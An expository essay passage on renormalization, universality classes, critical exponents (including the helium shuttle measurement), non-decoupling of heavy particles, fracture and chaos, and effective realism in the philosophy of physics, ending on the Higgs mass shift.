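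The next step is to add up the probabilities for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1. If s₁ and s₃ agree, the sum is 2 cosh 4K, where cosh x is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. If they disagree, the effects of the two bonds cancel and the sum is 2. The spin in the middle therefore makes agreement between its neighbours more likely by a factor of cosh 4K. A direct bond of strength K′ would do so by a factor of e^(2K′). Setting the two factors equal gives

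K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K

*Renormalization group flow and fixed-point in tensor network representations* (2024) gives the same rule as tanh K′ = tanh² 2K. The rule's only fixed point besides K = 0 and infinite K is K = 0.3047. The table shows what happens to two magnets that start close to this point, one slightly warmer and one slightly colder.

| Rounds | Width of a block, in original spacings | K, starting from 0.30 | K, starting from 0.31 |
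|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.096 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.005 | 1.943 |

The two magnets are hard to tell apart on the scale of a few spins. On the scale of a thousand spins, the first magnet's blocks behave as if they were independent, while nearly all of the second's line up. The distance from the fixed point is a relevant parameter, like the mean of the random numbers.

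The rate at which the two columns separate gives the exponent ν. Close to the fixed point, each round multiplies the distance from it by the slope of the rule there, which is 2 tanh 4K = 1.679. Each round also halves the correlation length, counted in grid spacings, because the spacing has doubled. So a magnet 1.679 times further from the critical point has half the correlation length. With ξ proportional to the distance to the power −ν, this means that 1.679^ν = 2, and

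ν = ln 2 / ln 1.679 ≈ 1.34

*Continued functions and critical exponents* (2023) states that, in general, a coarse-graining that enlarges the spacing by a factor b has slope b^(1/ν) at the fixed point.

The correct values are 0.4407 for the critical point and 1 for ν, so the rule is wrong by about a third on both. Moving the bonds causes the error. If we remove spins from a square grid without moving any bonds, the remaining spins acquire new interactions, between diagonal neighbours and among groups of four, and every further round adds more complicated ones. A rule with the single parameter K cannot represent them all. *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) truncates the interactions differently, using K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K, which has a fixed point at 0.507. Each step enlarges the spacing by a factor of √2, so the slope at the fixed point gives a ν of about 0.93.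 According to *Block Renormalization for quantum Ising models in dimension d=2* (2014), more elaborate schemes of this kind give values very close to 1, but none that treats both directions of the grid alike has given exactly 1.

In one dimension, Migdal and Kadanoff's rule has no bonds to move and is exact. It becomes K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K, which always makes K smaller, so a chain of spins with short-range interactions has no critical point above absolute zero. In three dimensions the rule does give a critical point, but with ν ≈ 1.06, far from the correct 0.63. The rule is useful for showing where critical exponents come from, but calculating them accurately requires other methods.

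### Universality classes

A real magnet has many more parameters than K. Its atoms may interact with their second and third neighbours, or sit on a different kind of lattice. Each set of parameters is a starting point for the flow, and each material has a critical temperature at which it flows to neither the disordered nor the fully aligned state. If materials at their critical temperatures all flow to the same fixed point, they have the same exponents, because the exponents depend only on how quickly small deviations from that point grow or shrink. Their critical temperatures still differ, since these depend on where each material starts.

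A universality class consists of all systems that flow to the same fixed point and so share the same large-scale laws. A system's dimension, the symmetry of whatever becomes ordered, and the range of the interactions usually determine its class near a continuous phase transition.

Dimension matters because it determines how many neighbours can reinforce one another. Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, tracked the Ising class's exponents as the dimension varied continuously. Their table implies that ν falls from 1 in two dimensions to 0.63 in three and 0.5 in four, while η falls from 0.25 to 0.036 and then to zero. The four-dimensional values are those of van der Waals and Weiss, whose theories ignore fluctuations. With enough neighbours, these fluctuations no longer affect the exponents.

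A uniaxial magnet is symmetric in that reversing every spin leaves its energy unchanged. A fluid resembles it if we divide space into small cells and call a cell "up" when it is denser than the critical density and "down" when it is less dense. Liquid and vapour are not exact mirror images, but the difference does not change the exponents once the experimenter has adjusted the pressure. Rychkov (2020), in *3D Ising Model*, infers from this that the fixed point has exactly two relevant parameters. An experimenter has to set both the temperature and the pressure of a fluid to reach its critical point. For a magnet, setting the external magnetic field to zero fixes one of the two parameters, so only the temperature has to be adjusted.

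These growth rates are now known precisely. Each time the width of the blocks doubles, a small error in the temperature grows by a factor of 3.0, and a small magnetic field by a factor of 5.6. The slowest-shrinking irrelevant parameter that respects the symmetry falls to 0.56 of its previous size. The influence of the grid's axes falls to about a quarter, so a magnet built on a cubic grid looks the same in every direction at large enough scales.

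If the spins can turn within a plane, like the hands of a clock, the system has a different symmetry and belongs to a different class, called the XY class. If they can point in any direction in space, as in iron to a good approximation, the system belongs to a third class, with ν close to 0.71.

A magnet whose spins can point in only twelve evenly spaced directions belongs to the XY class, even though it lacks the full symmetry of a circle. Hasenbusch (2025), in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling*, collects estimates of how fast a preference for particular directions grows or shrinks near the XY fixed point. Each time the width doubles, a preference for one axis grows by a factor of about 3.4 and a preference for three directions by 1.9, so either one takes the system away from the XY class. A preference for four directions shrinks by only 7 per cent, and a preference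 for twelve shrinks by a factor of more than 3,000.

These rates apply only close to the fixed point. A model in which each spin has four possible directions starts too far from that point. It is mathematically the same as two separate Ising models, so it has Ising exponents. In simulations of a model with five directions, the full symmetry of the circle reappears at large scales. The symmetry of the parts therefore suggests which class a system belongs to, but confirming this takes a calculation or an experiment.

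The range of the interactions affects critical behaviour if they weaken slowly enough for distant parts of the system to act on one another directly. For the Ising class in three dimensions, the dividing line is an interaction energy that falls off as about 1/r^4.96. The attraction between neutral molecules falls off faster, as 1/r⁶, so it counts as short-range.

All of this applies only if the transition is continuous. When water boils at sea level, its density jumps from one value to another, its correlation length stays finite, and its boiling point is specific to water. Some models that look like candidates for a universality class also have discontinuous transitions. In one, each site of a three-dimensional grid can be in any of three equivalent states. Simulations indicate that its correlation length stops growing at about ten grid spacings. Rychkov lists as an open problem proving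 that no slightly altered version of this model could have a continuous transition.

### How well the numbers agree

Physicists have calculated the exponents of the three-dimensional Ising class in several ways that share few assumptions. One is to simulate a particular model, using random numbers to determine how the spins flip. Wilson and Michael Fisher used another, which expands the exponents in powers of 4 − d, where d is the number of dimensions of the system.

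The most accurate method, the conformal bootstrap, uses no microscopic model. It assumes that the correlations at a critical point keep their form under conformal transformations, which can stretch space by different amounts in different places but preserve angles. One can calculate the correlation between four points by first combining the points into pairs, and every way of pairing them must give the same answer. This is impossible for most values of the exponents, and a computer can rule those values out. With only the symmetry and the number of relevant parameters as further inputs, a small island of possible values remains. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) used a larger set of these consistency conditions than before and shrank the island by a factor of about 50.

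The table combines their values, and the simulation results they quote, with Rychkov's summary of the expansion method and of laboratory measurements.

| Method | ν | η |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal bootstrap | 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012 | 0.036297612 ± 0.000000048 |
| Simulation | 0.62998 ± 0.00005 | 0.036284 ± 0.000040 |
| Expansion around four dimensions | 0.6292 ± 0.0005 | 0.0362 ± 0.0006 |
| Experiments on fluids, liquid mixtures and uniaxial magnets | 0.63 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
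| Theories of van der Waals and Weiss | 0.5 | 0 |

The bootstrap and the simulation agree to about one part in ten thousand on ν, although one uses only symmetry and consistency while the other follows individual spins on a grid. This is strong evidence that the exponents don't depend on the details of the grid, but weaker evidence about real fluids and magnets. The experimental row is Rychkov's rough summary of measurements about twenty years old. They easily rule out ν = 0.5 and favour the Ising class over the XY class, whose ν is 0.67, but they aren't accurate enough to test anything beyond the second digit.

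Gravity is one reason fluids are hard to measure near their critical points. A fluid there is so compressible that its own weight makes it denser at the bottom of the container than at the top. Lipa, Nissen and colleagues note in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity* that in a xenon sample a millimetre high, this distorts measurements taken within about one part in ten thousand of the critical temperature. Further from that temperature, the irrelevant parameters shift the measured exponent because their effects have not faded over a large enough distance.

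Parts of the theory remain unproven. Mathematicians have proved that the two-dimensional Ising model is conformally invariant at its critical point, but nobody has derived the three-dimensional fixed point from the spins on the grid. Nobody has shown either that there is only one fixed point with the symmetry and the two relevant parameters of the Ising class. The bootstrap calculations still allow a larger region of values besides the small island. Rychkov expects only one fixed point because, in experiments, different uniaxial magnets have the same exponents, and so do different fluids.

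### The helium experiment in orbit

The most precise measurement of a critical exponent comes from liquid helium. At 2.17 degrees above absolute zero, helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. Physicists call this the lambda transition because a graph of the specific heat (the heat needed to warm a given amount of helium by one degree) looks like the Greek letter λ. At the transition, a quantum wave that extends through the liquid becomes ordered. The wave has a size and a phase at each point, and the phase is an angle, like the direction of a spin that can turn in a plane. Helium should therefore belong to the XY class. *Bootstrap and Amplitudes* (2020) contrasts helium's ν of about 0.67 with the 0.63 of an ordinary liquid–vapour critical point. Two fluids can therefore belong to different classes, while each shares its exponents with a kind of magnet.

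Near the transition, the specific heat follows

C = (A/α) |t|^(−α) × (1 + corrections) + B

where A and the corrections differ between the two sides of the transition. The exponent α is related to ν by α = 2 − 3ν. It is close to zero, and that makes it hard to measure. With α = −0.0127, the factor |t|^(−α) falls only to 0.77 as |t| goes from one to a billionth. To determine α, an experimenter has to measure over many powers of ten in temperature and get extremely close to the transition.

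On the ground, gravity prevents this. The liquid's weight raises the pressure at the bottom of the sample, which shifts the transition temperature by about 1.3 millionths of a degree per centimetre of depth. Lipa and colleagues calculated that reducing the shift to a billionth of a degree would require a layer of helium about a hundredth of a millimetre thick. That close to the transition, the correlation length would be greater than the thickness of the layer, so the helium would no longer behave like a large sample.

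In 1992 they sent the experiment into orbit on the Space Shuttle Columbia. A hollow copper sphere held the helium inside four temperature-control stages. A heater gave the helium small pulses of energy, and thermometers based on a magnetic salt measured the warming with a resolution better than a billionth of a degree. The shuttle's slow accelerations were less than 0.003% of normal gravity, too little to blur the transition noticeably in a sample 3.5 centimetres across. The team got to within two billionths of a degree of the transition and saw no sign of rounding.

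Their final analysis gave α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003, or ν = 0.6709 ± 0.0001. This was a success for the theory at the time, because two recent calculations had given values of α on either side of the measurement, −0.0113 ± 0.0010 and −0.0146 ± 0.0008. The ratio of the constants A above and below the transition, which should also be the same throughout the class, was 1.053 ± 0.002 and agreed with a theoretical estimate.

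Theorists have since reduced their errors, and their results no longer agree with the shuttle measurement. A 2019 bootstrap calculation, reviewed in Rychkov and Su's *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023), gave ν = 0.67175 ± 0.00010. Hasenbusch's 2025 simulations gave 0.671718 ± 0.000023. The shuttle value is lower than both by about eight times its own quoted error. The table lists these values with the other measurements in Hasenbusch's summary, including those on two magnetic materials.

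| System or method | Year | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Helium, superfluid fraction | 1984 | 0.6717 ± 0.0004 |
| Helium, specific heat in orbit | 2003 (final analysis) | 0.6709 ± 0.0001 |
| SmMnO₃ (magnet), specific heat | 2012 | 0.6710 ± 0.0003 |
| CsMnF₃ (magnet), heat diffusion | 2014 | 0.6710 ± 0.0007 |
| CsMnF₃ (magnet), specific heat | 2014 | 0.6720 ± 0.0013 |
| Conformal bootstrap | 2019 | 0.67175 ± 0.00010 |
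| Simulation | 2025 | 0.671718 ± 0.000023 |

All the values of ν lie within about 0.2 per cent of one another, although one of the systems is a superfluid and two are magnetic crystals. The dispute is over the fourth digit. But a 0.1 per cent difference in ν changes α, whose current theoretical value is −0.0152, by about a sixth, so the conflict is large compared with the precision that Lipa and colleagues claimed.

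Rychkov and Su consider the experimental value decisively ruled out and suggest that its error may be too small. Hasenbusch also has little doubt about the theoretical value. Shalaby (2020), in *The λ-point anomaly in view of the seven-loop Hypergeometric resummation*, obtained 0.6711 ± 0.0007, which is compatible with both values and so too imprecise to decide between them.

The experiment's history gives some support to Rychkov and Su. The first analysis of the same flight gave α = −0.0105 ± 0.0004. The team then looked harder for systematic errors and included measurements they had set aside because of doubts about calibration. α moved by 0.0022, almost six times the original error. A second shift of about the same size in the same direction would bring it into line with theory. The analysis fits α together with A, B and several corrections, and a change in one can partly offset a change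 in another. Hasenbusch met this problem when he simulated a model without removing the leading correction. A fit that looked statistically sound gave a value of η that was wrong by about nine times its apparent error.

Lipa and colleagues did examine such effects, however, and estimated that gravity, the container's surface and the terms missing from their formula would each shift α by less than 0.0001, far too little to explain the conflict. Some other measurements are also lower than theory. Two that used temperature waves in the superfluid gave 0.6705 ± 0.0006 and 0.67016 ± 0.00008 for an exponent that should equal ν, although the second error covers only statistical uncertainty in the wave speed. If the theoretical value is right, several experiments have errors in the same direction.

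Dommes, Erramilli and colleagues (2026) still use the 2019 value for the XY class in *Bootstrapping currents and stress tensors in 3d CFTs*. They expect a larger set of consistency conditions to narrow its uncertainty considerably, as happened for the Ising class. A more precise prediction would not explain the measurement, which would probably require a fresh analysis of the shuttle data or a new experiment. Lipa and colleagues warned that such flights were so extremely expensive that an independent check was unlikely for a long time.

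## When do microscopic details decide the large-scale outcome?

Heavy particles usually affect low-energy physics only through a few constants, and a magnet's microscopic details affect its behaviour near the critical point mainly by determining its universality class. In other known cases, microscopic details still affect large-scale behaviour, for different reasons, and some of these cases are easier to recognise in advance than others.

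### Heavy particles that do not decouple

The decoupling theorem assumes that interaction strengths stay fixed as a particle's mass grows. The top quark violates this assumption. In the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, quarks get their masses from the Higgs field, which has the same value, v = 246 GeV, throughout empty space. A quark's mass is

m = yv/√2

where y is the strength of its coupling to the field. Since v is the same for all quarks, a heavier quark must have a stronger coupling. The top, at 172 GeV, has a y of about 1. Its partner, the bottom quark, is about 40 times lighter.

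Pich distinguishes two ways of making a particle heavy in this theory. The effects of heavy particles fade, consistent with the theorem, if v grows while the couplings stay fixed, but they may not fade if a coupling grows while v stays fixed. For example, Fermi's constant would stay the same if the W boson's mass and coupling grew in proportion.

The top quark's best-known effect is on the masses of the W and Z bosons. To a first approximation, a symmetry of the Higgs field fixes their ratio, so that

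ρ = M_W² / (M_Z² cos²θ) = 1

where θ is an angle that experimenters can measure separately, from the way the Z couples to electrons and other particles. But W and Z bosons also interact with top and bottom quarks that appear briefly and vanish. The unequal masses of these two quarks break the symmetry and shift ρ. *Radiative Corrections in Precision Electroweak Physics* (2012) gives the leading shift as

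Δρ = 3G_F m_t² / (8√2π²)

where m_t is the top's mass. The result is about 0.009, and a top quark twice as heavy would have four times the effect. Rothstein, in *TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theories*, notes that the shift would vanish if the top and bottom had equal masses. Even then the pair would not decouple completely. Pich's calculations for an additional pair of very heavy quarks with equal masses give no shift in ρ, but they do give constant shifts in other quantities, however heavy the pair is.

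A shift of 0.009 in ρ raises the predicted mass of the W by about 0.5 GeV. This effect was large enough for physicists to estimate the top quark's mass before anyone had produced one. Without such evidence, according to *Heavy quarks, from discovery to precision* (2011), they might have expected the top to be only slightly heavier than the known quarks. *Review of top quark mass measurements in CMS* (2024) recounts that experiments on mesons containing bottom quarks had given lower limits between 45 and 90 GeV. Precise measurements of the Z at the LEP collider near Geneva then narrowed the range. *Top-Quark Physics* (2017) quotes an estimate from LEP alone of 173 GeV, with an uncertainty of about 13 GeV from the measurements and about 19 GeV from the unknown mass of the Higgs boson.

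A 1994 fit to a wider set of data gave 169 GeV, with an error of about 17 GeV, if the Higgs boson had a mass of 300 GeV. Reina and Silvestrini (2025), in *Electroweak precision tests*, compare this with the first direct measurement, 180 ± 12 GeV, which followed in 1995. The agreement is good, although both errors were large. The estimate also assumed that no other unknown particle was shifting ρ, so its success was evidence against such particles too. (The Higgs boson's mass enters these calculations only through its logarithm, and the same method therefore gave a much rougher estimate of it.)

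Physicists could still build an effective theory without the top quark, but they would have to measure ρ as an extra constant instead of predicting that it equals one. They would also have to accept a lower cut-off than the top's mass might suggest. Rothstein shows that when a particle gets its large mass from a strong coupling, the terms it leaves behind shrink as powers of E/v instead of E/m, so making the particle heavier doesn't extend the energy range of the theory that omits it.

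### Terms that shrink but cannot be zero

An irrelevant term shrinks under repeated coarse-graining, and it is tempting to set it to zero at the end. For some quantities this gives the wrong answer, and physicists then call the term dangerously irrelevant. The standard example is the Ising model in more than four dimensions, where fluctuations no longer affect the exponents and a simple theory of the magnetization m is accurate. In equilibrium, m takes the value that minimises the free energy

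f = ½rm² + ¼um⁴

Here r is proportional to T − T_c, and u is a positive constant that depends on the interactions between spins. Below the critical temperature r is negative, and the minimum is at

m = √(−r/u)

The magnetization therefore vanishes as the square root of the distance from T_c, which means that β = 1/2.

Each time the width of the blocks doubles, u is multiplied by 2^(4−d), where d is the number of dimensions. In five dimensions it halves, so u is irrelevant. But if u were zero, the free energy below T_c would be ½rm² with r negative, so it would fall without limit as m grew and there would be no equilibrium.

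Dropping u also gives the wrong exponent. Suppose we coarse-grain a five-dimensional magnet until its blocks are as wide as the correlation length. The magnetization is then

m = |t|^(3/4) × M(u|t|^(1/2))

where t is the relative distance from the critical temperature and M is the magnetization of the coarse-grained magnet, which depends on what remains of u. If M approached a constant as u|t|^(1/2) went to zero, β would be 3/4. In fact M grows as one over the square root of that quantity. This contributes a factor of |t|^(−1/4), and β comes out at the correct 1/2. The difference is large. When the temperature moves a hundred times closer to T_c, the magnetization falls to a tenth of its previous value, while an exponent of 3/4 would make it fall to about a thirtieth.

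Berche, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, credit Michael Fisher with finding the error, in lectures he gave in 1982. Physicists had assumed, as they usually do without saying so, that functions such as M stay finite and non-zero as the irrelevant terms vanish. The renormalization group itself was sound. Fisher thought the cases where this assumption fails were uncommon but not truly exceptional. For instance, temperature is dangerously irrelevant in a three-dimensional magnet whose atoms each feel a different random field.

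The same term can be dangerous for one quantity and harmless for another. *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (2024) finds that the specific heat below T_c is proportional to 1/u, while the leading part of the susceptibility, the magnet's response to a small magnetic field, doesn't depend on u. The relation between exponents that the helium researchers used, α = 2 − 3ν, is the three-dimensional case of α = 2 − dν. This general relation fails in five dimensions, where it gives α = −1/2 instead of the correct value, zero. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* reports rigorous proofs that relations of this kind fail for Ising-like models above four dimensions.

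Physicists still dispute how far the influence of u extends. The usual argument predicts that the susceptibility of a finite magnet of width L grows as L² at the critical point. Simulations of five-dimensional magnets with opposite edges joined together gave L^(5/2) instead. Berche and colleagues conclude that u alters the correlations between spins as well as the free energy. *Finite-size scaling above the upper critical dimension* (Wittmann and Young, 2014) had disputed earlier claims of this sort. It found that the modified law applies only to fluctuations of the magnet as a whole, and that correlations have a single exponent η. In its simulations of magnets with free edges, the susceptibility grew as L² at the true critical temperature and as L^(5/2) at the slightly different temperature where a finite magnet responds most strongly.

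### Averages and extremes

Many large-scale quantities are averages over the parts, so no single part matters much. One example is the stiffness of a solid, which measures how much force it takes to stretch it slightly. But the breaking strength of a brittle solid depends on a single crack, because the solid breaks when its most dangerous crack begins to spread.

In 1921 the British engineer Alan Griffith worked out when this happens. Suppose a plate under a stress σ contains a crack of length 2a. For each unit of the plate's thickness, the crack releases an elastic energy of πa²σ²/E, where E is the stiffness. It also costs a surface energy of 4aγ, where γ is the energy needed to create a unit area of new surface. The released energy grows as the square of the crack's length and the cost only in proportion to it, so beyond a certain length the crack lowers the total energy by growing. Setting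 the two rates of change equal gives the stress at which the plate breaks:

σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

For glass, E is about 70 billion pascals and γ is about 1 joule per square metre. A crack with a = 1 micrometre reduces the strength to about 210 megapascals, and one with a = 100 micrometres reduces it to about 21 megapascals. In a one-centimetre cube, the larger crack would change the stiffness by only a few parts in a million.

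A larger piece of material is more likely to contain a long crack. The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull described this in 1939 by treating a solid as a chain, which holds only if every link holds. In his model, a piece of volume V survives a stress σ with probability

exp[−(V/V₀)(σ/σ₀)^k]

where V₀ and σ₀ are constants. The exponent k, called the Weibull modulus, is large when the strengths of similar pieces are nearly equal and small when they vary widely. Two pieces have the same chance of surviving if Vσ^k is the same for both, so the strength is proportional to V^(−1/k). With a modulus of 5, a piece with a thousand times the volume has a strength of

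1000^(−1/5) ≈ 0.25

times that of the original. The large piece is as stiff per unit area as the small one, but it breaks at a quarter of the stress.

Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its relative variation between samples vanishes as the system grows. Stiffness is self-averaging. If different regions of the material vary independently, a thousandfold increase in volume reduces the relative variation in stiffness by a factor of about 32. In Weibull's model, the relative variation in strength is the same at every size, about 23 per cent for a Weibull modulus of 5.

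Strength still follows a law that we can derive by a kind of coarse-graining. We take the smaller of two random strengths and rescale it, rather than adding two random numbers as in the central limit theorem. Weibull's distribution is a fixed point of this procedure, but each value of k gives a different fixed point, and k depends on how rare the longest cracks are. If the number of cracks longer than a falls off as a^(−p), Griffith's formula gives k = 2p. Two batches of glass with the same chemistry, stiffness and average crack length can therefore have different values of k if one was handled more roughly.

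This makes strength hard to predict from small samples. The stress that breaks half of the large pieces in the example would break only 0.07 per cent of the small ones. Fifty tests on small pieces would be ample for predicting stiffness, but an engineer who tests fifty for strength will probably see none break at that stress, and so has to assume that the formula holds far into the tail of the distribution.

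Whether the worst part decides the outcome also depends on how the parts are connected. When one strand of a rope snaps, the others take over its load. If many strands share the load equally, the strength per strand approaches a fixed value, so the rope's strength is self-averaging again.

### Chaotic amplification

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. A simple example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). A small error in x doubles at each step on average, so an initial error of one part in ten billion becomes as large as x itself after about 33 steps. Making the starting value a thousand times more accurate delays this by only ten steps.

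The statistics of the sequence are much easier to predict. For almost every starting value, x spends exactly one third of its time below 1/4 in the long run, and its average is 1/2. These predictions don't require knowing the tenth decimal place of the starting value. Similarly, we can predict waves on water without knowing exactly how each molecule moves, even though the molecules also move chaotically.

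Chaos is more of an obstacle when a system has no gap between its scales. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in a turbulent atmosphere spread from small eddies to larger ones. Suppose an error in eddies of one size spoils the forecast for eddies twice as wide in about the time that the larger ones take to turn over. In the standard theory of turbulence, this time falls to 0.63 of its value whenever the width halves. The total time for an error to climb from the very smallest eddies to the largest is then

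1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7

times the turnover time of the largest. Measuring ever smaller eddies could not extend the forecast beyond this limit, which Lorenz put at a little over two weeks for the weather. The average temperature in January is predictable much further ahead.

A small change in a chaotic system's rules can replace its statistical laws. If the 4 in the example becomes 3.83, almost every sequence settles into a repeating cycle of three values, and the old statistics no longer apply. Some systems can also settle into more than one long-term pattern, depending on where they start.

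### Which failures can a theorist foresee?

Theorists can identify a dangerously irrelevant term by calculation alone. They have to work out how the quantity they want to predict behaves as the term goes to zero, as well as how fast the term shrinks. If the quantity diverges or vanishes in that limit, they have to keep the term. They can also detect chaos from the equations by solving them for two nearly identical starting points and measuring how fast the solutions separate.

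Non-decoupling is harder to foresee because it depends on how the heavy particles get their masses. Someone who knows the full theory can check whether the couplings grow with the masses. There may still be a clue when only the light particles are known. Pich points out that removing the top quark while keeping the bottom leaves an incomplete family of particles, which spoils a cancellation that the symmetry of the weak force requires. Physicists who had found the bottom quark therefore had a reason to expect a partner, but they needed measurements to determine its mass.

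For fracture, the equations of a smooth elastic solid show a sign of failure only if the model includes a crack. The calculated stress then grows without limit towards the crack's tip, a sign that the theory has failed there. For a block without cracks, the equations are consistent, but they contain no information about the flaws in a real block. Manufacturers of brittle parts therefore often load every part beyond its working stress at the factory, so that those with the most dangerous cracks break before they are used.

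## Does the robustness cover microscopic physics nobody has thought of?

Decoupling and universality are results about theories that physicists can write down, but the true physics at very short distances may be of a kind nobody has written down yet. Some philosophers think we can still tell which parts of today's theories will hold even then.

They are responding to an old argument against scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true even about things we can't observe. Past theories predicted well while relying on things that don't exist, such as the ether that was supposed to carry light, so today's theories may be wrong in the same way. Realists usually reply that the parts responsible for a theory's success tend to survive in later theories, but it is hard to identify those parts in advance.

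Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, and James Fraser (2018) proposed using the renormalization group to do this. If a statement holds whatever we assume about physics beyond the cut-off, new discoveries there shouldn't overturn it. For example, Fermi's theory gave decay rates that survived the discovery of the W boson, but its claim that the particles meet at a single point did not. Fraser concedes that predicting what will survive can look impossible in general, but thinks it may be feasible one theory at a time. Chen (2023), in *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?*, calls the position effective realism. On this view, we should believe in what a theory describes within its range of validity and suspend judgement about the rest.

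Effective realism has older sources. In 1993 Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber used effective field theory to argue that the physical world consists of nearly autonomous layers. In the dispute that Castellani describes, they argued against Steven Weinberg that the series of theories is endless. Whichever side is right, effective realism requires only that the description of a layer survive changes in the layers below.

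The other source is the philosopher William Wimsatt, who called a thing robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Physicists came to believe in molecules partly because very different experiments gave the same number of them in a given amount of gas. In effective realism, different assumptions about short-distance physics take the place of the different experiments. But Wimsatt warned that methods can look independent while sharing a mistaken assumption.

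### Theories outside the space

The renormalization group acts on a space of theories. Each point is a Lagrangian, specified by the constants in front of its terms, and the point moves as the cut-off is lowered. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski analysed this flow for a single field whose particles have no spin. Far below the initial cut-off, theories from a wide range of starting points ended up very close to a three-dimensional surface, so three constants were enough to describe them. Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, notes that this result holds only if the starting theory differs slightly from one in which the field doesn't interact.

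Her main objection, from Ruetsche (2018), *Renormalization Group Realism*, would apply even without that restriction. Every point in the space is a quantum theory of a known kind of field in a known kind of spacetime. A proof that all these theories agree at low energies doesn't cover theories outside the space. The sceptic used to suggest that the true theory might differ from ours, and can now suggest that it might lie outside the space. In Ruetsche's phrase, the sceptical possibilities "retreat a level". History gives this suggestion some support, since a physicist in 1850 could have tried every imaginable force between Newtonian particles without arriving at quantum mechanics.

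Theorists have constructed an example in which decoupling fails, using a different kind of space from the usual one. In some proposals for combining gravity with quantum theory, an object's positions along two different directions can't both be exact. The product of the two uncertainties is at least about the square of the Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres). A process squeezed into a tiny interval in one direction must then spread out in the other, so physics at extremely short distances affects physics at long ones. *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (Branahl, 2024) cites the observation that an effective field theorist living in such a space could not make sense of the long-distance effects. Nobody has evidence that real space is like this.

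Spacetime is also the shared assumption that physicists have most reason to doubt. Crowther (2014), in *Appearing Out of Nowhere*, discusses approaches to quantum gravity in which spacetime is absent from the basic description and appears only at larger scales. But Chen points out that effective field theories rely on a background spacetime defined down to arbitrarily small distances, far beyond their own cut-offs. Effective realists have trouble believing in that background because most of it lies outside the range they trust, but the theory's explanations use it, so they can't easily drop it.

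*Particles, Cutoffs and Inequivalent Representations* (2017) describes a debate about quantum field theories with a cut-off, in which David Wallace and Doreen Fraser draw opposite conclusions from the insensitivity to short-distance details. Wallace takes it as a reason not to worry about what happens beyond the cut-off. Fraser replies that if many short-distance theories give the same predictions, their success can't show which of them is true. Her point counts against claims about the shortest distances, but we can make predictions at longer distances without knowing which theory is true.

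### Replies from theory and from the record

One reply to Ruetsche is that the space of theories is larger than it looks. The theorem that justifies the recipe for effective field theories assumes only certain symmetries and a few basic requirements on scattering at low energies. The theory at high energies need not be a field theory. String theory, for example, isn't one in the usual sense. A theory from outside the space would therefore cause trouble only if it violated one of these assumptions at energies we can reach, and experimenters can look for such violations. The simplest theories with inexact positions violate one because they single out particular directions in physical space. The reply is incomplete, however, because Weinberg, who stated the theorem in 1979, remarked that as far as he knew nobody had proved it.

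The other reply rests on the record of successful predictions, not on a theorem about a space of theories. Nineteenth-century physicists worked out the speed of water waves from the equations of fluids. Quantum mechanics later replaced their picture of molecules with one none of them had imagined, but the formula for the waves stayed the same.

The same period provides a partial counterexample. According to classical physics, warming a gas of two-atom molecules such as nitrogen by one degree should take heat equal to 7/2 times Boltzmann's constant per molecule. At room temperature the measured figure is 5/2. James Clerk Maxwell called this the greatest difficulty yet for the molecular theory. The cause was quantum mechanics, which keeps the molecules from vibrating at ordinary temperatures. Unknown microscopic physics had greatly changed a macroscopic quantity. This made no difference to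 an engineer who used the measured heat capacity, but a theorist who calculated it from the supposed behaviour of the molecules got a value 40 per cent too high.

So the record favours theories whose constants come from measurement, but only over the range in which people have tested them. It may also make effective theories look somewhat more reliable than they are, since textbooks preserve the ones that worked. Because this evidence is inductive, it can't rule out Ruetsche's possibilities. But a sceptic who doubts a particular prediction has to explain why unknown physics should disturb it when it hasn't disturbed similar predictions.

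Ruetsche has since questioned an explanation that applies inside the space. Physicists usually explain why the Standard Model contains only terms up to dimension four by saying that the flow suppresses all the others. To compare constants with different units, they multiply each by a power of the moving cut-off. Fermi's constant times the square of the cut-off falls from 0.12 at 100 GeV to 0.000012 at 1 GeV. Ruetsche observes that using a fixed energy instead would cancel the units equally well, and the number would then not shrink. She suspects that the explanation depends on a convenient convention.

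The convention affects the constants but not the results of experiments. The effects of a dimension-six term shrink as the square of the energy, however we define the constants. The moving cut-off is the natural choice because it follows the energy of the experiment. Ruetsche also objects that the explanation leads us to expect only terms up to dimension four, although Fermi's theory, a standard effective theory, has a term of dimension six. Strictly, the explanation implies only that such terms have weak effects at low energy, and the weak force is weak there.

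### The mass of the Higgs boson

Using measured constants protects the predictions, but it leaves open why the constants have the values they do. In the Standard Model, the Higgs boson's mass m raises this question most sharply. Its square is the sum of a short-distance value and a shift caused by other particles that appear briefly and vanish. Branahl gives the shift, to a first approximation, as

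shift in m² = (Λ²/16π²) × (−6y² + 9g²/4 + 3g′²/4 + 6λ)

Here Λ is the cut-off, y is the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field (about 1), g and g′ are the strengths of the electroweak forces (about 0.65 and 0.36), and λ is the strength of the Higgs field's interaction with itself (about 0.13). The bracket comes to about −4, so the shift is about −0.025Λ².

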